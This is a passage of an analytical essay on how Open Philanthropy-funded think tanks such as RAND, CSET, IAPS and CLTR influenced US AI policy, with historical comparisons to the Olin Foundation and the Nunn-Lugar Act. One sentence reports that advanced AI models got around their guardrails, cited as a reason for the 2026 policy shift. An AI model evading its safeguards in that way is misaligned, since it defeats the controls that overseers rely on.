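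Cruz is hostile to RAND, and his letter connects the order to a supposed campaign to censor Americans and wrongly calls Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of AI companies. But RAND accepts that its staff helped with the order, so that part is probably true. Its spokesman replied that RAND exists to research critical topics and share the results, according to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023). A spokesperson was more specific in Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force against Trump's AI* (2025), saying that Matheny had "no role" in the order but that researchers provided technical expertise and analysis when policymakers asked for it.

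Sources disagree about who had the ideas. Liberty Nation, a conservative website, repeats a distinction that an AI researcher drew for Politico: RAND is providing technical assistance if it helps officials draft their own priorities, but it is an "influence operation" if it is the "initial recommender" of key provisions. The wording is unfriendly, but the distinction is right. Applying it would require seeing the drafts and the requests for them.

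The ideas could also have come from elsewhere. Alstott had worked at the White House before joining RAND, so he may have been passing his former colleagues' ideas back to them. OpenAI's chief executive had also endorsed licensing, which is stricter than reporting, at a Senate hearing in May. Some kind of reporting rule seems likely even without RAND, but its staff probably affected the details and perhaps how soon the White House had workable text.

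It is less clear what Open Philanthropy's money added. RAND's *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI* (2023) records Matheny's Senate testimony on 8 March 2023, and the first gift came in April. Alstott's licensing proposal was circulating among congressional staff by 19 April, so he had probably started on it before the money could have made a difference. RAND already had access to Congress and at least some of the ideas, and the gift most likely paid for more people to develop them.

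RAND's influence came through private drafts and testimony, and owed little to the careful review that earns its reports their reputation. RAND attaches a note to such testimony saying that it isn't a research publication. Working this way probably made RAND faster, but it also meant that senators heard an alarming claim before RAND published its experimental evidence. Alstott told them that existing models could already assist terrorists with attacks that would cause pandemics. Mitt Romney said that testimony from Alstott and others "underscored the fright that exists in my soul", according to *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. RAND's own experiment on that summer's models, published the following year, found no measurable benefit to an attacker. Both statements can be true, since the assistance may be real but too small to measure.

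The hearing's three witnesses were Alstott, Gregory Allen of CSIS and Dewey Murdick of CSET (U.S. Senate, 2023). Open Philanthropy had funded all three institutions, though it had given CSIS very little. Established think tanks and CSET could therefore all get witnesses before senators in 2023. The hearing isn't a fair test of the new organizations, because IAPS hadn't yet launched as a think tank and CLTR works in London.

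### CSET and the chip controls

In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales of the most advanced computer chips to China. CSET had already studied chip supply chains, but personnel moves are better evidence of its influence than the timing of its research. Matheny entered the White House in March 2021 and brought in Ben Buchanan from CSET. The Washington Examiner repeats Semafor's description of Buchanan as "one of the key architects" of the effort to restrict chip exports.

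CSET's role is harder to judge than Buchanan's, which is fairly well established. He already taught at Georgetown, so he might have reached the White House anyway. But Matheny, who hired him, had worked with him at CSET. If the centre hadn't existed, somebody else might have had the job, perhaps with similar views, since many people outside CSET also worried about Chinese technology.

Matheny had planned to work this way before CSET opened. In a 2017 speech to effective altruists, people who try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers, he called government positions "low-hanging fruit" and said that even fairly junior ones could have enormous influence. An unnamed former defence official told Fox News that Matheny has been placing people who share his fears of AI ever since. RAND's spokesperson said he just wants to encourage talented young people to enter public service.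 Teles and Schmitt propose a standard under which staff turnover can be a sign of success. Whatever Matheny's motives, CSET met that standard when its director and a senior researcher left for the White House.

The hosted centre and the established think tank were also linked by the same group of colleagues, so the chip controls credited to the first and the 2023 order credited to the second are not separate experiments. Matheny ran CSET, then worked in the White House alongside Alstott, and then ran RAND. Alstott and Murdick had both worked at IARPA, the intelligence research agency that Matheny once directed. The cases may be better evidence about these colleagues than about either kind of institution.

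### Cases with weaker links

At first glance, RAND's work on protecting model weights seems to have influenced policy. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024) described how companies could keep spies and criminals from stealing a trained model. Section 6601 of the *FY2026 NDAA*, the annual defence act Congress passed in December 2025, requires the director of the National Security Agency to write guidance on defending AI systems against theft or sabotage by other countries. A related bill, the *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act*, calls for an "AI Security Playbook", which FedScoop reports would cover protections for model weights and ways to fight insider threats.

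The defence act matches RAND's report in timing and subject, but the public evidence shows no further link. Congress has its own reasons to worry about Chinese spies. The act also covers more than the report did. Apollo Research (2025), a group that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, pointed out that the act requires standards for testing AI in the intelligence agencies.

RAND's claim to influence on this subject is stronger for the 2023 order, which made companies report how they protect their weights. RAND published an interim version of the report that year, with Alstott and Matheny among the co-authors. If Alstott's team was drafting text for the White House, it probably drew on its own research. The final report's acknowledgments include Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's co-founder, and one of its two peer reviewers worked at CNAS, which Open Philanthropy also funded. Teles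 and Schmitt worried about this kind of closeness, though it doesn't make the review a bad one.

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) claims a slower success, achieved without an AI grant from Open Philanthropy. In 2020 it first published a proposal for "focused research organizations", teams that take on a well-defined scientific problem too large for a university laboratory and not immediately profitable for a company. The White House supported them in its AI Action Plan in July 2025, which FAS believes was the first time the American government had explicitly embraced the model. FAS doesn't claim sole credit, and shouldn't, because philanthropists had by then put more than $100 million into such organizations. Officials may have been more impressed by seeing them work than by reading the proposal.

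There is good evidence that CNAS responds quickly, but little evidence that its responses have affected policy. On 16 May 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman testified to the Senate about AI regulation. The next day, CNAS (2023) published reactions from researchers on the project that Open Philanthropy was funding, and offered the researchers to journalists for interviews. CNAS (2025) also has a page on the White House's AI Action Plan, dated the day the plan was released. Journalists find these quick responses useful, and a Senate aide might too, but the 2023 comments came too late to influence the hearing itself.

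### Why the new organizations are hard to judge

IAPS has worked on chip smuggling and on ways to check where exported chips end up, and members of Congress have proposed bills on the same problem. CLTR has urged the British government to collect reports of AI incidents. Both look like the early stages of influence, but working on the same subject as policymakers is weak evidence of influence for new and established organizations alike.

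We know about RAND's private drafts from people who wanted to expose them. A reporter spent months on the story, and a senator then demanded documents. A group with a dozen or so employees rarely gets that kind of attention. The new groups also leave few traces of their work. In 2023 the team that became IAPS planned to advise better-known organizations, which would then get the credit, and CLTR comments on drafts that the public doesn't see. If either had changed a policy this way, we might well not know.

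IAPS and CLTR have also had little time to influence policy, about five years combined, since their first general support grants from Open Philanthropy in 2024. If each group had a 10% chance per year of visibly changing an important policy, the chance that neither would have done so by now would be 0.9^5, or 59%. At 20% per year, it would be 33%. A lack of visible policy changes so far would therefore be a poor reason to stop funding them.

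### Speed to publication and speed to influence

| Case | Grant | Product | Policy act | Time from grant to act | Evidence of a link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, reporting rules | April 2023 | Private drafts; testimony in September 2023 | Executive order, October 2023 | 6 months | Strong for help with drafting, weaker for the ideas |
| CSET, chip controls | January 2019 | Research on chip supply chains | Export controls, October 2022 | 45 months | Strong for Buchanan, weak for the research |
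| RAND, model weights | April 2023 | Reports in 2023 and 2024 | Defence act, December 2025 | 32 months | Shared subject |
| FAS, research organizations | None from Open Philanthropy | Proposal in 2020 | AI Action Plan, July 2025 | 5 years from the proposal | The federation's own claim |

(The third row assumes that Open Philanthropy's first gift helped to pay for the research on model weights.)

Both established and new organizations seem able to publish quickly. CNAS announced its AI project within weeks of its 2022 grant because it already had the staff, and the group that became IAPS planned to give AI companies new recommendations every two to four weeks. An organization that has to hire first will be slower, whatever its age. Measuring speed from the date of Open Philanthropy's grant makes little sense for CLTR, which had published *Future Proof* three years earlier.

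Influence took much longer, except in RAND's first case. Timing probably explains most of the gap between RAND's six months and CSET's 45, rather than any advantage of established think tanks. In January 2019 no White House was about to write rules for powerful AI models. By April 2023 ChatGPT had appeared, and officials urgently wanted advice from people they already knew. A centre like CSET with the same staff might have done just as well that year. The six-month figure also leaves out the time it took to form RAND's team. If one counts from the launch of CSET, where Matheny worked before he went to the White House and RAND, the order took 57 months.

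There is really only one case of rapid influence, and it came in a year when almost anyone with AI expertise and friends in the White House could have influenced policy quickly. It suggests that a funder who needs results within months should pay people whom officials already consult. We can't tell from it whether RAND's name would have been enough without Alstott, or whether Alstott could have done the same from a new organization.

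### What lasted

RAND's fastest success lasted less than 15 months. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. His AI Action Plan later said the order had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime".

Teles and Schmitt recommend asking whether a policy lasts, and the quick route looks worst by that measure. A few White House staff can write an executive order in months without winning a vote, but the next president can cancel it immediately. A law takes longer to pass and needs support from more people, who may then defend it. The defence act's guidance on AI theft came two years after Biden's order, but a new president can't cancel it just by signing an order. If a funder judged its grantees only on speed, it would push them towards policies that are less likely to last.

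The Trump administration also rescinded a Biden rule on chip exports. This was probably the broader January 2025 rule set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which added a control on exporting model weights. If so, the original 2022 controls outlasted both the order and the administration that wrote them.

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed his own order on the security of advanced AI. It calls for a classified process to decide which models have cyber abilities that need special attention. Companies can voluntarily give the government access to such models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners, according to the Federal Register. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that some of the tasks in Trump's order resemble those in Biden's, although Trump's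 order focuses on cybersecurity rather than AI safety in general.

This is closer than Biden's order to what Alstott asked for in 2023 in that someone outside the company may examine a model before its release, but further from it in that companies can decline. Other explanations for the change are better than RAND's influence. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* attributes the administration's change of mind to advanced models that got around their guardrails and to disputes with AI companies over the control of their systems. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, gave most of the credit to the increasing capabilities of AI, even though he had good reason to credit campaigners. By July the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities, and after that the problem was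 clear without a think tank pointing it out.

A think tank might still have supplied the solution. NIST, the federal standards agency, already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic allowing it to examine their major models before release, so officials were familiar with the idea. Think tanks can help keep such ideas in circulation while nobody in power wants them. Teles and Schmitt consider this worth paying for because politics can change without warning. But a funder can use this argument to defend any grant that has not achieved anything yet.

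RAND adapted to the new administration. In 2025 its spokesperson told Fox News that much of its analysis concerned key parts of Trump's AI Action Plan, including AI evaluations, secure data centres and biosecurity. That shows RAND was working on White House priorities, but not that the White House took its advice. None of the evidence above for influence on the 2025 and 2026 measures is nearly as strong as RAND's written drafts of 2023.

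The link is no clearer in the states. Berger and Oehlsen say that Open Philanthropy has funded some, but not all, of the policy work they value. They don't say whether it funded work on California's SB 53, or which organizations worked on the bill. Advocacy groups and legislators' staff may well have mattered more to a state bill than any think tank in Washington.

The Biden administration set up an AI Safety Institute at NIST, and the Trump administration kept it but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In January 2026 Congress approved up to $10 million to expand it, according to Fortune (2026). The America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, has since complained that this is too little compared with what other countries spend on their own institutes.

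## What do earlier foundations' choices show?

Open Philanthropy's AI grants are too recent to show which route works better. Other foundations faced similar choices decades ago, and Open Philanthropy has paid researchers to study some of them. Its forerunner, GiveWell Labs, had found "very little of interest" when it looked for histories of foundations' successes and failures, according to Open Philanthropy's *Philanthropy's Success Stories*. The studies listed in Coefficient Giving's *History of Philanthropy* include one on the funders behind the Affordable Care Act and one on drug safety legislation. Karnofsky (2019), in *History of Philanthropy Literature Review*, introduced another on the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear disarmament.

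These cases are mostly famous successes, so they are a poor guide to how often a strategy works. Suppose foundations backed 90 established institutions, nine of them successfully, and started ten new organizations, four of them successfully. Historians who wrote only about successes would describe nine established institutions and four new ones. Their readers might well conclude that funding established institutions works better, although the success rate for new ones was four times as high.

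Political scientist Steven Teles, who co-wrote the article on evaluating advocacy, also wrote *The Rise of the Conservative Legal Movement* (2008). The book is a better guide because it covers the movement's mistakes as well as its successes, as Crooked Timber's *Teles Seminar* notes. The John M. Olin Foundation, one of the movement's main donors, funded both prestigious institutions and upstarts.

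### Harvard or George Mason?

The industrialist John Olin, who died in 1982, wanted his foundation to spend all its money within a generation. The foundation never had more than $118 million in assets, according to National Review (2005). Its largest project was law and economics, which uses economic reasoning to study legal rules. In the 1960s the field was a niche subject at Chicago and Yale. By the late 1980s it was an established part of American legal education, according to *Gindis and Medema on Henry Manne* (2026).

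Teles describes two strategies, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *Thoughts on Steven M. Teles* quotes. The "Fabian" strategy, named after British socialists who favoured gradual change, was to pay for programmes inside elite law schools. The "Gramscian" one, after the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci, was to build a parallel institution at George Mason University in Virginia. The university had started its law school in 1979 by taking over a low-ranked one in Washington. It later hired Henry Manne, a law and economics scholar, as dean and gave him unusual powers to remake it. (So even the Gramscian school didn't start from nothing.)

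James Piereson, who directed the John M. Olin Foundation for its last 20 years, explained in Philanthropy Roundtable's *Planting Seeds of Liberty* why it funded the most influential schools. Those schools train young professors and produce the ideas that shape a discipline, so he thought money would have the most effect there. Schools such as Harvard and Chicago received about $200,000 to $1 million a year. The foundation also expected less prominent schools to copy the leading ones, and they did, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Olin Brings Economic Logic Into Our Legal System*.

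That account puts the total at more than $68 million from 1977 to 2002, while Piereson put it at around $60 million. Both figures are well below the $102 million that Open Philanthropy recommended for CSET in under three years, though inflation accounts for some of the difference.

According to Farrell's summary in *Fabians and Gramscians in law and economics* (2009), Teles concluded that the elite programmes influenced the field more than George Mason did but lost the ideological coherence that George Mason kept. Moderate liberals came to dominate law and economics, and the work became so mathematical that many law professors couldn't follow it.

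George Mason had one kind of influence that Harvard didn't. Its Law and Economics Center ran seminars for judges, and Piereson wrote that about 40% of sitting federal judges had attended. That complicates the apparently strong case for funding established institutions if a donor wants influence and new ones if a donor wants agreement. The center began at the University of Miami, where the foundation gave it $100,000 in 1974, and moved to Emory University before coming to George Mason, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Linking Law and Economics*. Manne had worked at all three universities, so much of what George Mason achieved may have depended on him, just as RAND's AI work has depended on Matheny.

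Farrell thinks Teles underrates the elite programmes, because a diluted ideology can spread much further than a pure one. He gives the example of Robert Litan, a former Clinton administration official who led another foundation's law and economics programme. Litan called the field politically neutral, but also hoped that new regulation after the financial crisis wouldn't kill off risk-taking. Farrell doubts that someone left of centre would have said this 30 years earlier, though he admits he can't prove that law and economics caused the change.

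He also suspects that George Mason's success made it harder for the school to hire. It had hired good libertarian scholars whom other schools overlooked, but once Manne and others had persuaded the profession to value such scholars, richer schools could hire them first. IAPS has a similar problem if RAND can recruit the managers IAPS trains.

### What Olin learned about control

Piereson advised donors to fund academic programmes for three to five years at a time and renew only those that did well. He warned against endowments because a donor loses all control after writing the cheque, though the foundation seems to have broken this rule itself, since Philanthropy Roundtable credits it with endowing some professorships. He also advised donors not to dictate appointments or name a programme after the conclusion they wanted. He said they should find a tenured professor who already wanted to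 run the programme, and go elsewhere if there was none. A friend at another foundation described the same approach as funding people rather than institutions.

Open Philanthropy has followed much of this advice, whether or not Olin was its source. It gave CNAS three years of funding at a time, and it made large gifts to RAND only after Matheny arrived.

The foundation's failures support the rule about chefs. It spent more than $500,000 each on programmes at Duke and the University of Pennsylvania, then stopped because they had too little impact, according to a New York Times article quoted in Leiter Reports' *Right-Wing Olin Foundation, Major Benefactor of Law & Economics, is Closing Up* (2005). The blog describes Duke as an especially odd choice, because it was weaker in economic analysis than any other top law school, and suggests that the foundation was "beguiled by the institutional aura".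 The blog is openly hostile to the foundation, but the criticism is plausible, and a funder choosing among famous Washington think tanks could easily make the same mistake. Because the foundation could stop funding the two programmes, it lost about $1 million on them, out of more than $60 million.

A less visible failure may have occurred at Yale, where the Olin Foundation paid for student fellowships. In 2000 its staff noted with satisfaction that 61 former fellows were law professors. David Bernstein, a former fellow who became a professor at George Mason, wrote on The Volokh Conspiracy that Yale gave students aid only according to need, so Olin's money replaced aid that the school would have paid anyway. By his account, the fellows got nothing extra, and Yale could spend the savings on whatever it liked. He allows that the money may have persuaded sceptical professors to tolerate the rest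 of the programme.

The foundation counted the successful people who had held its fellowships, but it needed to know how many of them would have become law professors without the fellowships. Open Philanthropy could make the same error with a grant to a think tank such as CNAS if it counts the AI reports CNAS publishes without estimating how many CNAS would have published without the grant.

Some of Olin's experience doesn't apply to Open Philanthropy, because Olin had a political direction in mind. Piereson told the Times that he saw law and economics as "a way into the law schools" because economic analysis tends to make people more conservative, so the subject's appeal to liberals was a partial disappointment. Open Philanthropy was unsure which AI policies would help, so it had less to lose from disagreement. It might copy Olin's method by paying for a kind of work rather than a conclusion.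 Testing AI models for dangerous capabilities would be a good choice, since an institution has to examine the risk to do it but doesn't have to commit to a policy.

Olin also had more time. Piereson warned that donors might wait a decade or more for results, because students have to become professors before they can influence a field. Someone who expects transformative AI within a few years can't wait that long. But Open Philanthropy has less persuading to do, because officials have wanted advice about AI since ChatGPT came out. Manne spent years convincing law professors that economics was worth learning, partly through summer schools, and *Gindis and Medema on Henry Manne* argues that even he would have failed without a wider demand for social science in law schools.

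Manne could also turn to other donors, such as the Liberty Fund, according to U.S. Intellectual History Blog (2014). A young AI think tank has fewer alternatives to Coefficient Giving, so mistakenly ending its funding would do more damage.

### New groups that worked and new groups that didn't

One of Olin's smallest grants may have been its best. In 1982 it gave $20,000 to help law students hold a conference, which led to the Federalist Society, now an influential network of conservative and libertarian lawyers. The society's president, Eugene Meyer, said it wasn't clear that the group would have existed without Olin. *What Consequences Do Ideas Have*, a review of Teles's book, ranks law and economics, Olin's largest project, as the least important of the movement's three parts, behind the Federalist Society and conservative public interest law firms.

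People remember this conference because of what came after it, and forget the student conferences that led nowhere, so it doesn't show that small grants to students beat large grants to Harvard. But most small grants to founders can fail without the funder losing much money. Open Philanthropy's early grant to the project that became MATS was a similar bet.

Teles thought the society succeeded partly because it hosted debates and didn't take positions, so conservatives and libertarians with very different views could feel welcome. A think tank that publishes recommendations can't fully copy this, but it could hold debates between people who fear extinction and people who worry more about present harms. This might also help with the complaint that Open Philanthropy's money crowds out the second group.

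The early conservative law firms are the clearest failures. In the 1970s businessmen paid for new organizations to fight environmental groups and other liberal litigators in court. The Pacific Legal Foundation, for example, got some of its support from the California Chamber of Commerce, which worried about delays to the Trans-Alaska Pipeline, according to Heilbrunn (2010). Many of these firms struggled even though they had plenty of money. FindLaw's *The Successes and Failures of Political Conservatism in Legal Academia and Practice* gives the example of the Mountain States Legal Foundation, which the brewer Joseph Coors founded and supported, and blames its struggles on its closeness to business.

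That closeness let the press dismiss the firms as servants of their donors. It also meant the firms sometimes had to drop promising free-market cases that threatened a backer, since many companies benefit from regulations that hurt their competitors. The next generation, including the Institute for Justice, relied mostly on individuals and foundations with no stake in the cases, and did much better. Its founders had also learned from liberal groups how to choose sympathetic clients, so the change of donors doesn't fully explain the improvement.

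The closest parallel in AI policy is a think tank that depends on an AI company, or on a foundation that owns a large part of one. Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic raised a milder version of this problem. Given this history, IAPS is probably right to refuse company money, even though refusing it makes IAPS more dependent on Coefficient Giving.

### Sixteen years for a think tank

A single generous donor can also make a think tank more independent. Open Philanthropy commissioned the historian Ben Soskis to study the Center for Global Development, which Ed Scott had conceived and funded. Soskis compared the center with similar think tanks that had no such donor. Some of these were "acting like consulting firms", bidding for short contracts from the United Nations and governments, and had less time for independent projects that might have great influence and attract new donors.

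The dependence ratio does not measure who chooses a think tank's research questions. By that ratio, a think tank with 20 government clients looks safer than one with a single donor, even if the clients choose all its questions. IAPS, with its general support, may be freer to choose its work than a RAND researcher who has to find contracts.

Open Philanthropy described the center as a story "spanning 16 years" of a philanthropist having outsized impact through a long-term bet on a new institution. Open Philanthropy isn't a neutral judge, because its own forerunner chose the center for a grant from Good Ventures in 2013. A single success also can't show how often such bets succeed. Still, the case suggests that a new think tank needs a longer commitment than a two-year grant. CSET's first grant, which covered five years, was closer to Scott's approach than anything Open Philanthropy has given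 IAPS, though Open Philanthropy could still renew IAPS's grant several times.

### Four weeks for a law

The Center for Global Development had years to build a reputation, but the scholars behind the Nunn-Lugar Act, the 1991 law on securing Soviet nuclear weapons, had almost no time. The Soviet Union had more than 27,000 nuclear weapons and more than a million people working at its nuclear facilities. Dick Cheney, then Secretary of Defense, calculated that even if the Soviets kept control of 99% of their weapons, they could lose as many as 250.

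Ash Carter gave his report to Senator Nunn in early November. Nunn later recalled that he and Senator Lugar then brought in other senators and built a consensus "within about three to four weeks," according to a speech quoted by Muehlhauser. Carter and three Senate aides stayed behind after his briefing to draft the bill. If a foundation had responded to the crisis by founding a think tank, the new organization would not have been ready before the Senate acted.

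Carnegie and MacArthur could move quickly because the experts already existed. Carter's report was a Harvard study, and according to Open Philanthropy, the two foundations had also paid for research at Brookings on "cooperative security", an approach to nuclear disarmament. Carnegie's president then arranged the meeting with the senators, so some of the access came from the funder itself. Open Philanthropy would find this hard to copy because, after Politico's articles, critics would see a meeting between its chief executive, a grantee and two senators about AI legislation as proof of what they had been saying. It therefore needs grantees who can get their own meetings more than Carnegie did.

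Even if the foundations only sped up a law that was already coming, passing it a few weeks earlier could have mattered a lot while the Soviet state was collapsing. The programme also lasted much longer than Biden's order on AI. It was still operating two decades later, probably in part because a law with a sponsor from each party created it.

AI policy is harder in most other respects. Hardly anyone in Washington saw any benefit in loose Soviet warheads, whereas people dispute the effects of most AI policies. The warheads also belonged to governments that could accept American money to dismantle them, but the most advanced AI systems belong to private companies that profit from them and can lobby against restrictions.

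Nunn-Lugar is strong evidence that foundations should fund people officials will listen to, and do so before a crisis begins. It is weaker evidence for funding old institutions, because no young think tank was competing with Harvard for the senators' attention. A group founded in 1985 would have had six years to build relationships in the Senate and might have done just as well. IAPS will have had a similar amount of time if the chance to pass AI legislation comes in 2030, but it may come sooner.
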